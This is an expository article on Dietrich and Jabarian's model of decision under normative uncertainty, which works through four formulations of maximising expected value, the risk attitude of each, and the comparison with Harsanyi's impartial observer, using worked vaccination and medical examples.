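# Dietrich and Jabarian's theory of decision under normative uncertainty

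## What problem do Dietrich and Jabarian address, and what does their model assume?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options. It has mostly dealt with agents who are uncertain about facts, such as what the weather will be or who will win an election. But an agent can know all the facts and still not know how good an option is, because she is unsure what makes things good. Philosophers call this normative uncertainty, and since the 1990s they have written a good deal about how to act under it. In *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, Dietrich and Jabarian (2021) model both kinds of uncertainty together and ask what the most popular rule in the field, "maximise expected value", amounts to when both are present. The article appeared online in *Economics & Philosophy* on 11 October 2021 and in print in November 2022 (volume 38, issue 3, pages 372–394).

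The example in the Paris School of Economics' summary of an earlier version, Dietrich and Jabarian's *Decision under Normative Uncertainty*, is a public health institution considering compulsory vaccination. Even if the institution knows every fact about the policy, including that it will raise the population's welfare, it can still be unsure whether the policy is good, since many citizens do not want the injection and the policy overrides their will. A clinical trial can show whether a vaccine works, but it cannot show how much the citizens' freedom is worth compared with the gain in health.

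Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts, such as what an option will lead to. Normative uncertainty is uncertainty about value, such as which moral theory is correct. It can also concern a single parameter, as when someone is certain that inequality is bad but unsure how bad, or certain that future well-being counts for less than present well-being but unsure how much less. Dietrich and Jabarian distinguish uncertainty about a parameter from uncertainty about the principle, but their model handles both in the same way.

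They also take no side on whether the uncertainty is ultimately about objective facts, subjective facts or something that people construct. Jabarian's doctoral thesis, *Opérationnaliser l'incertitude morale* (2023), restates the model and describes several ways to interpret it. Credence one half in a theory of value may mean believing to degree one half that the theory is true, or that it describes what one really wants. For those who think that moral judgements are not beliefs, it may mean being half inclined towards the desires that the theory represents.

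### Options, valuations and credences

The agent faces a set of options. The model represents her uncertainty about value with a finite set of valuations. A valuation v is a function that assigns a real number v(a) to each option a. Each valuation stands for one first-order theory that she thinks possible, such as a utilitarian, egalitarian or deontological theory. She assigns each valuation a credence Pr(v), her probability that v is correct. Credences are non-negative and sum to 1.

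An option now has as many values as there are valuations, and the agent needs one. A meta-theory is a rule V that turns valuations and credences into a single overall value V(a) for each option. Dietrich and Jabarian start with two examples. The first is the credence-weighted average, which they call Standard Expectationalism:

V(a) = Σ Pr(v)v(a), summing over the valuations.

The second is maximin, which takes the lowest value that the option might have:

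V(a) = min v(a), over the valuations with non-zero credence.

Standard Expectationalism and Maximin can give opposite verdicts in the vaccination case. Suppose the institution has credence 0.6 in a welfare-based valuation that gives compulsion the value 10, and credence 0.4 in a consent-based valuation that gives it −6. Both valuations give a voluntary scheme the value 0. The average for compulsion is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−6) = 3.6, so Standard Expectationalism favours compulsion. Maximin favours the voluntary scheme because compulsion might be worth −6, and it would still do so if the institution's credence in the consent-based valuation fell to one in a thousand.

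This disagreement has a famous precedent in the debate between the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. Both imagined an agent who must choose for a society before knowing which member she will be. Harsanyi defended an expected-utility rule, and Rawls defended maximin. Dietrich and Jabarian point out that their debate can be reread as one about normative uncertainty, where the probability of being a given person corresponds to the credence in a given valuation. Harsanyi's rule still differs slightly from Standard Expectationalism, for a reason related to risk.

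To add factual uncertainty to the model, Dietrich and Jabarian treat every option as a lottery over outcomes, where an outcome is what is the case once all factual uncertainty is resolved. A lottery a gives each outcome x a probability a(x). The probabilities sum to 1, and only finitely many are above zero. If the vaccine has a 90 per cent chance of working, compulsion is a lottery with probability 0.9 on "protected and coerced" and 0.1 on "unprotected and coerced". The options include at least the riskless lotteries, which put probability 1 on a single outcome. The value v(x) of an outcome is the value of the riskless lottery that yields it.

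An outcome can include the agent's intentions or the context in which she chose, as well as the consequences of her act. This allows the model to represent deontological valuations. If outcomes contained only consequences, the model would cover only agents who are certain that consequentialism is true.

A "world" is a pair (x, v) of an outcome and a valuation, which together leave no uncertainty. The world (x, v) has probability a(x)Pr(v) under option a. In the example, the world in which the vaccine works and the welfare-based valuation is correct has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

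### Valuations that penalise risk

A valuation has to put a value on lotteries as well as on outcomes, and it can do so in more than one way. A valuation is of vNM type, after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory of 1944, if it values every option at the expected value of its outcome:

v(a) = Σ a(x)v(x), summing over the outcomes.

A vNM-type valuation must assign 2 to a lottery with an even chance of an outcome worth 4 and an outcome worth 0. In an example of Dietrich and Jabarian's, two risk-averse valuations assign it 1. Both value the outcomes at 4 and 0 but subtract 1 for the risk. Dietrich and Jabarian do not need a formula for this penalty, but averaging the square roots of the outcomes' values and squaring the result fits the example. The roots are 2 and 0, their average is 1, and the square of 1 is 1. This formula works for outcomes worth zero or more. A sure outcome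 keeps its full value because squaring undoes the root, so the valuation applies a penalty only for risk.

Dietrich and Jabarian are concerned with risk in value, not directly with risk in money. Most people would rather keep a fortune than toss a coin for double or nothing, but perhaps only because a second fortune would add much less value than the first. Someone who reasons this way may be neutral about risks in value. A valuation that is risk-averse in Dietrich and Jabarian's sense lowers the value of a gamble because it is risky, even after counting every outcome at its full value.

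The square-root valuation also shows that a valuation's ranking can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms without the valuation being of vNM type. Their theorem is that any ranking of lotteries that satisfies three axioms (weak order, continuity and independence) has a utility function whose expectation reproduces it. The square-root valuation ranks lotteries by the expectation of the root, so its ranking satisfies the axioms, but the values it assigns are not expected values. Harsanyi took the theorem's utility function to measure utility in the full sense, but Amartya Sen objected that it is only one of infinitely many functions that represent the same ranking. Dietrich and Jabarian side with Sen, and so treat the vNM property as one that a valuation may have or lack. Harsanyi's rule, which averages vNM utilities, therefore coincides with Standard Expectationalism when all the valuations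 are of vNM type, but can differ from it otherwise.

Dietrich and Jabarian do not build this view into their model. An agent may be certain that value is of vNM type, certain that it is not, or unsure. The model allows all three because a theory of normative uncertainty is supposed to tell people how to respond to the moral beliefs they have, including mistaken ones. Even if true value had to be of vNM type, the agent might not know it. Much earlier work assumed vNM-type valuations throughout, which Dietrich and Jabarian accept as an occasional working assumption. Dropping this assumption is important because the rival formulations of "maximise expected value" give different results only for an agent with some credence in a valuation that is not of vNM type.

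### What the assumptions exclude

The model is more restrictive in other respects. Dietrich and Jabarian assume that value is measurable, so that one option can be twice as valuable as another, or better by 2. They also assume that value is comparable across valuations, so that two theories can assign the same value to an option, or the same gain to moving from one option to another. They call these assumptions "strong and debatable". The model excludes theories that only rank options, without measuring how much better one is than the next, and theories whose units can't be compared with those of other theories. But people do have credence in such theories, and the argument for taking moral beliefs as they come seems to apply to them too. Dietrich and Jabarian reply that one can relax the assumptions, by different amounts for different formulations, and they leave the long dispute over comparing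 theories to others.

Values are real numbers, so no valuation can represent an absolute prohibition in the most natural way, by giving the forbidden option a value of minus infinity. Jabarian describes Doug, who can save ten people by telling a lie but has some credence in a theory on which lying is never permissible. If that theory gives lying a value of minus infinity, the lie has an expected value of minus infinity however small Doug's credence is, so maximizing expected value means letting the ten people die. The 2021 model avoids this result only by excluding the theory. An absolutist theory could be included if it gave lying a very large negative value instead, but then saving enough lives would outweigh the lie, which absolutists deny.

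The restriction to finitely many theories matters less. An agent who thinks that any discount rate between 0 and 5 per cent might be right has infinitely many valuations, and the model can only approximate her uncertainty with a finite grid of rates. Replacing the sums with integrals would presumably allow the model to represent it exactly.

The product a(x)Pr(v) is more restrictive. It treats the outcome of an option as independent of which valuation is correct, and Dietrich and Jabarian introduce it without defending it. This is harmless in the vaccine case, since whether the vaccine works has no bearing on whether freedom outweighs health. But the model does not fit options whose outcomes are evidence about value. Suppose a government refers the question to an ethics commission, and expects the commission to endorse compulsion with probability 0.8 if the welfare-based valuation is correct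 and 0.2 if it is not. The government has credence 0.5 in that valuation, so the overall probability of endorsement is 0.5. The model then assigns probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the commission endorsing compulsion and the welfare-based valuation being correct, whereas the government's own credences imply 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Dietrich and Jabarian add two further conditions when they define the rival formulations, because some of these require a valuation to rate a value prospect, meaning a probability distribution over levels of value. First, for each valuation and each value prospect, some option must offer that prospect. Second, a valuation must give the same value to any two options that offer the same prospect. They regard the first as a typical richness condition and the second as compatible with most or all theories that one would naturally consider. But both are somewhat restrictive.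 The first implies that, for every real number, some outcome has exactly that value, so no theory in the model can set an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. The second is a problem for anyone who thinks it better to toss a coin for a kidney than to give it directly to one of two equally needy patients. If the outcome is equally good whoever gets the kidney, the two options offer the same value prospect, so a valuation can't rank the toss higher. The model's notion of an outcome is broad enough to solve this by including the fairness of the toss in the outcome.

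### Why Savage's states are not enough

In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, an act leads to some consequence in each possible state of the world, and the agent has probabilities for states and utilities for consequences. An economist may wonder whether a new model is necessary, or whether each state could just include the answers to moral questions along with factual ones.

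In two states where the vaccine works, compulsion has the same consequence, a protected and coerced population. But if the welfare-based valuation is correct in the first state and the consent-based valuation in the second, then on the numbers above that consequence ought to have utility 10 in the first and −6 in the second. The state therefore fixes the utility, whereas in Savage's theory the agent supplies it. An extension of the theory, state-dependent utility, allows the utility of a consequence to vary with the state. Dietrich and Jabarian hold that even this does not let states determine utilities in the way required. They add that the move would undermine the structure of choice theory, which rests on beliefs and values as two independent components.

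The argument shows that one cannot reinterpret Savage's states and leave the rest of the theory unchanged, but it does not rule out that a modified version could work. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich 2019), an earlier version of the article, refers readers at this point to a non-standard analysis by the philosopher Stefan Riedener. The footnote in the final version omits this reference.

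### What kind of theory it is

Apart from the model, the article consists of definitions and three theorems about them. The theorems put four formulations of "maximise expected value" into a common form, show that all four belong to one general family, and state exactly when every member of the family agrees. None of them derives a decision rule from axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable way of ranking options should meet. Dietrich and Jabarian say they are asking how one could define the maximisation of expected value, not defending it. In *Decision under Normative Uncertainty*, the working paper from which the article grew, Dietrich and Jabarian (2018) went further and conditionally defended the formulation that follows the agent's own beliefs about risk.

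Dietrich and Jabarian have a separate paper on axioms, "Axiomatic foundations of normative uncertainty", which the article cites as a 2021 working paper. Jabarian still listed it as a draft "accessible upon request" in his thesis of September 2023, and it does not seem to have appeared since. The publication list on Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's page *M. Franz Dietrich*, which runs into 2026, includes the 2018 and 2021 versions of "Decision under normative uncertainty" but no axiomatic article or working paper. The article also discusses risk attitudes informally and refers readers to a companion paper for a fuller treatment, but that paper is not on the list either.

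## What can "maximise expected value" mean when facts and values are both uncertain?

An expected value is an average weighted by probabilities. An agent who is uncertain only about facts would naturally average the value of the outcomes. Dietrich and Jabarian ask "expected value of what?" because an agent who is also uncertain about value has more choices. She could average the values that her theories give to the option as a whole, including its risks, or the values they give to each possible outcome, and there are other candidates too.

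Earlier writers took for granted that expected value is the average of the option's value, which is Standard Expectationalism. William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend the same formula in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018). Dietrich did not think this assumption undermines the earlier work, since most arguments for or against maximising expected value do not depend on the formulation. But the formulation can change which option ranks best.

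### What an option offers at each stage of knowledge

An agent might know which world (x, v) she is in, and so know both the outcome and the correct valuation, or she might know only the valuation, only the outcome, or neither. The same option offers a different value prospect in each case.

In the compulsory vaccination example, suppose the vaccine has a 90 per cent chance of working. The institution has credence 0.6 in the welfare-based valuation and 0.4 in the consent-based one. Suppose also that on the welfare-based valuation, compulsion has a value of 10 if the vaccine works and 0 if it fails, while on the consent-based valuation it has a value of −6 either way.

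| What the institution knows | Value prospect of compulsion | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 with probability 0.54, 0 with probability 0.06, −6 with probability 0.4 | p_a |
| The welfare-based valuation is correct | 10 with probability 0.9, 0 with probability 0.1 | p_av |
| The vaccine works | 10 with probability 0.6, −6 with probability 0.4 | p_x |
| Both | 10 for certain | p_xv |

The probability of a value k in p_a is the sum of a(x)Pr(v) over all the worlds in which v(x) = k. The value −6, for instance, arises in two worlds, with probabilities 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so its probability is 0.4. The sum uses only the outcome probabilities a(x) for p_av, where the valuation is given, and only the credences Pr(v) for p_x, where the outcome is given. A value prospect gives the probability of each level of value, but not the outcomes and valuations that produce it.

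Dietrich and Jabarian call reasoning "ex ante" when it happens before the agent learns something and "ex post" when it happens afterwards. They compare the choice between the two with a dilemma about equality. If a coin toss decides which of two patients gets a single kidney, the patients are treated equally ex ante, because each has the same chance, but unequally ex post, because only one gets it. An egalitarian has to decide which kind of equality matters. An agent who maximises expected value faces a similar choice, but she can be ex ante about facts and ex post about values, or the other way round.

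### How a valuation can evaluate a prospect

Two of the four formulations require each valuation to put a value on a prospect. This is a technical problem, because valuations apply to options, and a value prospect is only a list of numbers with probabilities. Dietrich and Jabarian solve it by finding an option that matches the prospect. Suppose we want to know what v assigns to an even chance of value 1 or value 0. We take an outcome that v values at 1 and another that v values at 0, form the option that yields each with probability 1/2, and look up what v assigns to that option. In general:

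v(p) = v(a), for any option a such that p_av = p.

The model's richness condition guarantees that such an option exists, and its consistency condition that it does not matter which one we pick.

The definition lets us apply a valuation v to p_a, the prospect before the agent knows anything. This looks odd, because the probabilities in p_a partly reflect doubt about whether v is correct. Dietrich and Jabarian acknowledge this discrepancy and say they intend it, because ex-ante reasoning should concern how attractive the whole prospect is on average across the valuations. Each valuation then contributes both some of the levels of value in the prospect and an attitude to gambles over those levels.

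The second role is open to question. A risk-averse utilitarian theory covers gambles over welfare. Applying the same risk attitude to a gamble over whether utilitarianism is true is a further step. The definition takes this step automatically, because it derives v's evaluation of normative gambles from its evaluation of factual ones. Someone who thinks a moral theory has no bearing on uncertainty about whether that theory is true could reject this part of the model and accept the rest.

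### The four formulations

| Formulation | What the agent imagines knowing | Overall value V(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Expectationalism | The correct valuation | Σ Pr(v)v(a) |
| Ex-Post Expectationalism | The outcome and the correct valuation | Σ a(x)Pr(v)v(x) |
| Ex-Ante Expectationalism | Nothing | Σ Pr(v)v(p_a) |
| Reverse Expectationalism | The outcome | Σ a(x)Pr(v)v(p_x) |

The sums for Standard and Ex-Ante run over the valuations, and those for Ex-Post and Reverse run over the worlds.

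Under Standard Expectationalism, the agent takes the value that each valuation assigns to the risky option, with the outcome still uncertain, and averages these values by her credence in each valuation. Under Ex-Post Expectationalism, she takes the value of the outcome in each world, where both the facts and the correct valuation are settled, and averages over all the worlds, so no valuation has to evaluate a gamble.

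Ex-Ante Expectationalism puts all the uncertainty into one prospect. The agent works out how likely each level of value is overall, finds the value each valuation assigns to that prospect, and averages these values by credence. Under Reverse Expectationalism, she supposes that she knows the outcome but not how good it is, so each outcome has its own prospect. She uses the valuations to evaluate each of these prospects, then averages the results over the worlds.

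The formulas look less alike than they are. Dietrich and Jabarian's Theorem 1 puts all four into one form:

V(a) = Σ a(x)Pr(v)v(p), summing over the worlds.

Here p stands for p_av in Standard, p_xv in Ex-Post, p_a in Ex-Ante and p_x in Reverse. The proof for Standard starts from v(a) = v(p_av), which holds by the definition of how a valuation evaluates a prospect. The outcome probabilities a(x) sum to 1, so multiplying by their sum turns a sum over valuations into a sum over worlds without changing its value. The same multiplication works for Ex-Ante. For Ex-Post, v(x) equals v(p_xv), because a prospect that yields a value for certain is worth that value. Reverse already has the right form.

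All four average over the same worlds with the same weights, and differ only in how much uncertainty they leave inside the prospect. This difference explains their attitudes to risk. The valuations can penalise uncertainty that stays inside the prospect, but uncertainty that the agent first supposes away enters only through the weighted average, which applies no penalty.

### The same gamble from two sources

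Dietrich and Jabarian illustrate this with the two risk-averse valuations that assign a value of 1 to an even chance of 4 or 0. Each valuation has credence 1/2. Option 1 has one certain outcome, worth 4 on one valuation and 0 on the other. Option 2 is a factual coin toss between an outcome worth 4 on both valuations and an outcome worth 0 on both.

Jabarian has a medical case with the same numbers. Ann, Bob and Claire have a disease. Ann owns two grams of a medicine, which is just enough to cure her, while Bob and Claire need only one gram each. Each cure is worth 2. A health authority can confiscate Ann's medicine and cure Bob and Claire with it. Confiscation has value 4 under a utilitarian theory. Under a theory that also gives weight to property, the violation subtracts 4, which leaves 0. Confiscation therefore corresponds to option 1, since everyone knows what will happen but not how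 good it is.

In option 2, the authority instead leaves Ann her medicine and gives Bob a different drug, which only he can use. The drug cures Bob, but with probability 1/2 it has a terrible side effect that makes him worse off by 4. Two people recover either way, so under both theories the result is worth 4 without the side effect and 0 with it.

Before the authority knows anything, confiscation and the drug offer the same value prospect, an even chance of 4 or 0. The four formulations evaluate them as follows.

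- **Standard** averages what the valuations assign to each option. Confiscation gets 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 0 = 2. The drug gets 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.
- **Ex-Post** averages the value of the outcome. Confiscation has two possible worlds, worth 4 and 0, so it gets 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 0 = 2. The drug has four possible worlds with probability 1/4 each, worth 4, 4, 0 and 0, so it also gets 2.
- **Ex-Ante** has both valuations evaluate an even chance of 4 or 0. The drug offers exactly this prospect under either valuation, and both assign it 1, so v(p_a) = 1 for both. Confiscation and the drug each get 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.
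- **Reverse** takes the outcome as known. Confiscation has only one outcome, whose value is still an even chance of 4 or 0, and both valuations assign 1 to that. Confiscation gets 1. The drug leads either to an outcome worth 4 for certain or to one worth 0 for certain, so it gets 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 0 = 2.

The authority can also do nothing, in which case Ann cures herself. Both theories give this outcome the value 2. Doing nothing carries no risk of either kind, so every formulation also gives it the value 2.

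| | Standard | Ex-Post | Ex-Ante | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confiscate (option 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Give Bob the drug (option 2) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A small change breaks most of the ties here. Suppose doing nothing is worth only 1.5 under both theories, perhaps because inaction damages public trust in the authority. Standard Expectationalism now favours confiscation, Reverse favours the drug, and Ex-Ante favours doing nothing. Ex-Post ranks confiscation and the drug equally, ahead of doing nothing. The authority's beliefs about the facts and about morality are the same throughout.

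Dietrich and Jabarian mention in passing that maximin is similarly ambiguous. If we take the lowest value that any valuation assigns to the option, confiscation gets 0 and the drug gets 1. If we take the lowest value in any possible world, both get 0. If we take the lowest value that any valuation assigns to the full prospect, both get 1.

### Which risks each formulation penalises

Dietrich and Jabarian call a meta-theory risk-averse if it values options below the expected value of their outcome, and risk-neutral if it values them at that expected value. The expected value of the outcome is the Ex-Post score, so Ex-Post Expectationalism is risk-neutral by definition. The risk penalty under any other formulation is the Ex-Post score minus that formulation's score. In the medical case, Standard penalises only the drug, Reverse penalises only confiscation, and Ex-Ante penalises both. Each penalty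 is 1.

The penalties depend on where the risk comes from. The drug carries empirical risk, since the doubt is about what will happen, and confiscation carries normative risk, since the doubt is about what the result is worth. An option can also carry both. A meta-theory is "risk-impartial" if it uses the attitude to risk that the agent is certain is correct, rather than one built into the meta-theory. The authority is certain that risk aversion is correct, because both of its valuations are risk-averse, so an impartial meta-theory is risk-averse too.

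| | Neutral to normative risk | Impartial to normative risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral to empirical risk** | Ex-Post | Reverse |
| **Impartial to empirical risk** | Standard | Ex-Ante |

Standard Expectationalism averages valuations by credence, which makes it neutral only to normative risk. It applies each valuation to the whole option, so v(a) already includes any penalty for factual risk before the averaging. In the summary of their 2018 version, Dietrich and Jabarian correct the common impression that the formula is neutral to risk in general.

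An impartial evaluation can be risk-loving. If both valuations were risk-loving and assigned 3 to the coin toss, Ex-Ante would give 3 to both confiscation and the drug. Standard would give them 2 and 3 respectively, Reverse 3 and 2, and Ex-Post 2 and 2. An impartial evaluation also need not count every valuation's attitude to risk equally, since an agent can have more credence in one valuation than in another. Dietrich and Jabarian leave open what impartiality requires of an agent who is unsure which attitude to risk is correct, but the formulas still apply to her. If one valuation assigned 1 to the coin toss and the other assigned 2, Ex-Ante would give both options 1.5.

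Confiscation and the drug each carry one kind of risk, which makes the example easy to read but hides what happens when an option carries both. Consider a treatment that works half the time. Two valuations, with credence 1/2 each, agree that failure is worth 0, but one gives success the value 16 and the other gives it 4. Suppose both evaluate gambles by averaging the square roots of the values and squaring the result. Then:

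- Ex-Post averages 16, 4, 0 and 0, and gets 5.
- Reverse evaluates success as an even chance of 16 or 4, which is worth ((4 + 2)/2)² = 9, and failure as 0. The average is 4.5.
- Standard evaluates the treatment as an even chance of 16 or 0 under one valuation, worth (4/2)² = 4, and as an even chance of 4 or 0 under the other, worth (2/2)² = 1. The average is 2.5.
- Ex-Ante evaluates one prospect, with probability 1/4 of 16, 1/4 of 4 and 1/2 of 0. The average root is 1.5, so both valuations assign it 2.25.

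All four scores differ, with penalties of 0 for Ex-Post, 0.5 for Reverse, 2.5 for Standard and 2.75 for Ex-Ante. Reverse penalises only the normative risk and Standard only the empirical risk, but their penalties add up to 3, more than the 2.75 Ex-Ante deducts for both risks together. So one cannot in general calculate the Ex-Ante score by adding a penalty for normative risk to Standard's penalty.

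### The general scheme

The four formulations correspond to four things that an agent might imagine knowing, but she could imagine knowing many others. Dietrich and Jabarian represent a piece of information as a set I of worlds, namely those that are compatible with it. Learning that the vaccine works, for instance, leaves every world in which it works, whichever valuation is correct. The prospect of an option given I is a matter of ordinary conditional probability:

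p_aI(k) = (probability of the worlds in I where v(x) = k) ÷ (probability of I).

To get a complete rule, we need to say what the agent would know in every world. An information partition does this by dividing the worlds into pieces that do not overlap and that together cover all of them. In any given world, she knows which piece she is in and nothing more. Each partition yields a formulation:

V(a) = Σ a(x)Pr(v)v(p_aI), summing over the worlds, where I is the piece that contains (x, v).

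If a piece has probability zero under an option, the conditional prospect is undefined, but this does not matter because the worlds in that piece have zero weight.

Theorem 2 recovers the four formulations as special cases. A partition that puts every world in one piece gives Ex-Ante, since the agent learns nothing. If each world is its own piece, she learns everything, and the result is Ex-Post. Grouping the worlds by valuation gives Standard, and grouping them by outcome gives Reverse. Dietrich and Jabarian define Expectationalism as the view that the right meta-theory is one of the rules this scheme generates.

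Some of the other partitions are natural. Suppose an agent is unsure whether utilitarianism or egalitarianism is correct and, if it is egalitarianism, how bad inequality is. She could group the worlds by principle alone, without separating the egalitarian worlds by how bad inequality is. Her valuations could then penalise any factual risk and the risk from not knowing how bad inequality is, but not the risk from not knowing which principle is correct.

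Other partitions seem to have no good justification. There are 15 ways to partition the four possible worlds in the treatment example above. One separates the best world, where the treatment works and success is worth 16, from the other three. The best world has probability 1/4, so it contributes 1/4 × 16 = 4. Within the other three, the prospect is 4 with probability 1/3 and 0 with probability 2/3, which both valuations evaluate at (2/3)² = 4/9. These worlds have a total probability of 3/4, so they contribute 1/3, and the treatment's overall value is about 4.33. It is hard to see why anyone should reason as if she were about to learn only whether the best case had come true. But this rule fits the definition just as the four main ones do, because Dietrich and Jabarian don't restrict which partitions count.

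## When do the formulations agree, and which should one choose when they do not?

The formulations differ only because valuations can penalise or reward risk. In their Theorem 3, Dietrich and Jabarian state that all the rules in the family agree on the value of every option if and only if the agent has positive credence only in valuations of vNM type.

Dietrich and Jabarian think few people, if any, are certain that value is of vNM type. Anyone who is can reason in whichever way they find easiest.

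### Why certainty about vNM value removes the differences

A vNM-type valuation assigns every value prospect its average, because it values any option offering that prospect at the expected value of the option's outcome.

If the agent has credence only in such valuations, every formulation averages the value within each piece of its partition, then averages the results, weighting each piece by its probability. By the law of iterated expectations, this gives the same overall average however the worlds are divided.

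The treatment that works half the time has four possible worlds with probability 1/4 each, worth 16, 4, 0 and 0. If both valuations were of vNM type, the calculations would be:

- Ex-Ante averages all four values at once and gets 5. Ex-Post does the same sum.
- Standard gets 8 under one valuation and 2 under the other, which average 5.
- Reverse gets 10 if the treatment works and 0 if it fails, which average 5.
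- The odd partition that separates the best world from the other three gets 1/4 × 16 + 3/4 × 4/3 = 5.

With the square-root valuations, the same rules gave results from 2.25 to 5.

### Why doubt brings them back

Now suppose the agent has some credence in a valuation v that is not of vNM type. Then there is an option a that v does not value at the expected value of its outcome. Take two partitions that differ only among the worlds where v is correct. One puts all these worlds in a single piece, so v evaluates the option with its risk and contributes Pr(v)v(a) to the total. The other makes each of these worlds its own piece, so v evaluates only outcomes and contributes Pr(v)Σ a(x)v(x). Everything else is the same, so the totals differ by

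Pr(v)[v(a) − Σ a(x)v(x)],

which is not zero. For the drug in the medical case, the difference is 1/2 × (1 − 2) = −1/2.

The gap shrinks as the agent's credence in v falls, and would be only −0.01 at a credence of one in a hundred. An agent who is nearly certain that value is of vNM type can therefore often ignore the choice of formulation, unless her options are close in value or v's penalty is very large.

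Theorem 3 is about the whole family, but the four main formulations can agree under weaker conditions. One valuation starts from the worst value in a prospect and adds each improvement multiplied by q², where q is the chance of getting at least that much. It assigns 0 + 4 × (1/2)² = 1 to an even chance of 4 or 0. This is the economist Menahem Yaari's 1987 model of risk aversion, applied to value instead of money. A risk-loving counterpart multiplies by 2q − q² and assigns 3 to the same gamble.

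Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in each of these valuations, which agree about the value of every outcome. The average of q² and 2q − q² is q, so the penalty and the bonus cancel. All four main formulations therefore give every option its expected value, and the agent never has to choose among them, although neither valuation is of vNM type. Other members of the family still disagree, as the theorem implies. For example, a partition that separates the outcomes only under the risk-loving valuation gives the gamble a value of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.5 instead of 2.

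### An agent who is certain of one theory

The article does not work through the case of an agent with full credence in a single risk-averse valuation, but the results follow from its formulas. Suppose the valuation assigns 1 to a factual coin toss between outcomes worth 4 and 0. Standard Expectationalism gives the toss 1, because there is only one value to average. Ex-Ante also gives 1, because with only one valuation the full prospect is just the prospect under that valuation. Ex-Post averages the values of the outcomes and gives 2. Reverse also gives 2, because it treats the outcome as known, so risk aversion does not lower the value.

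If the alternative is a sure outcome worth 1.5, Ex-Post and Reverse recommend the toss, even though the only theory in which the agent has any credence recommends the sure outcome. This is a serious objection to both, because she has no normative uncertainty that could justify departing from that theory. Recommending the toss is also hard to reconcile with Dietrich and Jabarian's aim of taking people's moral beliefs at face value.

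A rule avoids this problem if its partition never separates two worlds that have the same valuation. Standard, Ex-Ante and the rule that groups worlds by moral principle all meet this condition, and they differ only in how they treat normative risk.

### The parallel with Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi's "impartial observer" is an agent in the "original position", who does not yet know which member of society she will be. She faces two lotteries, one over social outcomes and one over identities. An outcome paired with an identity corresponds to a world (x, v) in Dietrich and Jabarian's model. Harsanyi himself used the term "moral uncertainties" in 1975.

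Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem concludes that the observer ranks options by

U(a) = Σ w_i U_i(a), summing over the individuals,

where w_i is the probability of being individual i and U_i is that individual's vNM utility. He was most interested in the case where the observer is equally likely to be anyone, but an agent's credences in moral theories need not be equal. His Aggregation Theorem reaches a formula of the same shape from the Pareto Principle, which requires society to respect unanimous preferences. Its weights are only coefficients, so the Impartial Observer Theorem is the closer parallel.

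The formula looks like Standard Expectationalism, but it is open to Sen's objection about vNM utility, which the economist John Weymark shares. According to Greaves's (2017) summary in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, they object that although Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a sum of vNM utilities, he did nothing to connect these utilities with well-being, so utilitarianism does not follow.

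The distinction matters in the medical case. Suppose both theories evaluate gambles by averaging square roots and squaring the result, so that vNM utility is the square root of value. Confiscation has utility 2 under one theory and 0 under the other, which average to 1. The drug has an expected utility of 1 under both, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the two options equally. Standard Expectationalism averages values instead of utilities, so it gives confiscation 2 (the average of 4 and 0) and the drug 1.

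Dietrich and Jabarian compare Harsanyi's formula with Standard Expectationalism, but in this example the formula ranks the options as Ex-Ante does. Whenever all the theories evaluate gambles through the same square-root function, Ex-Ante averages the roots over all the worlds and squares the result, and squaring does not change the ranking. An agent who accepts Sen's objection can therefore still rank options as Harsanyi does, if she treats normative and factual risk alike.

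Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, drop the assumption that the observer must treat her two lotteries alike. In a 2009 draft, Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009) call outcome lotteries "life chances" and identity lotteries "accidents of birth". They assume that the observer adopts a person's preferences over life chances when she imagines being that person. They also assume independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, separately for each person's preferences over life chances and for the observer's over accidents of birth. With a technical condition, this gives

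V(a) = Σ w_i φ_i(U_i(a)),

where each φ_i is an increasing function that can convert a person's vNM utility into something else. If it converts utility into true value, the formula matches Standard Expectationalism. In the square-root example, φ_i squares the utility. The match covers only valuations that rank lotteries in accordance with the vNM axioms, which excludes the one based on Yaari's model.

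Grant and colleagues show that an observer who is also indifferent between accidents of birth and life chances must follow Harsanyi's formula. Harsanyi accepted this indifference. He argued that we need not toss a coin for an indivisible good, since the "great lottery of (pre-)life" has already given everyone an equal chance of being the person who gets it. His critics think the coin toss is fairer. The corresponding question for moral theories is whether an even chance of 4 or 0 has the same value when the doubt is about morality as when it is about the facts.

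### The case for Ex-Ante Expectationalism

In their 2018 working paper, Dietrich and Jabarian treat the two alike. They call Ex-Ante Expectationalism the "impartial value theory". Their conditional defence of it is that it respects the agent's beliefs about risk, whereas Standard Expectationalism imposes an ad hoc attitude towards normative risk. In the final article, they keep the term "risk-impartial" but write that defending the principle "goes beyond this paper".

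The fullest defence is in Jabarian's thesis, which draws on joint work with Dietrich. It rests on three principles:

- **Value-Prospect Principle.** The overall value of an option depends only on its full value prospect, p_a.
- **Risk-Attitudinal Unanimity Principle.** If all the valuations with non-zero credence share an attitude to risk, the meta-theory adopts it, even towards normative risk.
- **Risk-Attitudinal Impartiality Principle.** The meta-theory's attitude to risk impartially reflects the agent's credences about which attitude is correct.

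Jabarian gives the unanimity principle two formal versions. The qualitative version requires the meta-theory to be risk-averse if every credible valuation is risk-averse, and likewise for risk-neutral and risk-loving valuations. The quantitative version requires the meta-theory to have risk premium r for an option if every credible valuation has risk premium r for the option's full prospect p_a. A valuation's risk premium for a prospect is the prospect's average minus the value the valuation assigns to it, and a meta-theory's risk premium for an option is its risk penalty for that option.

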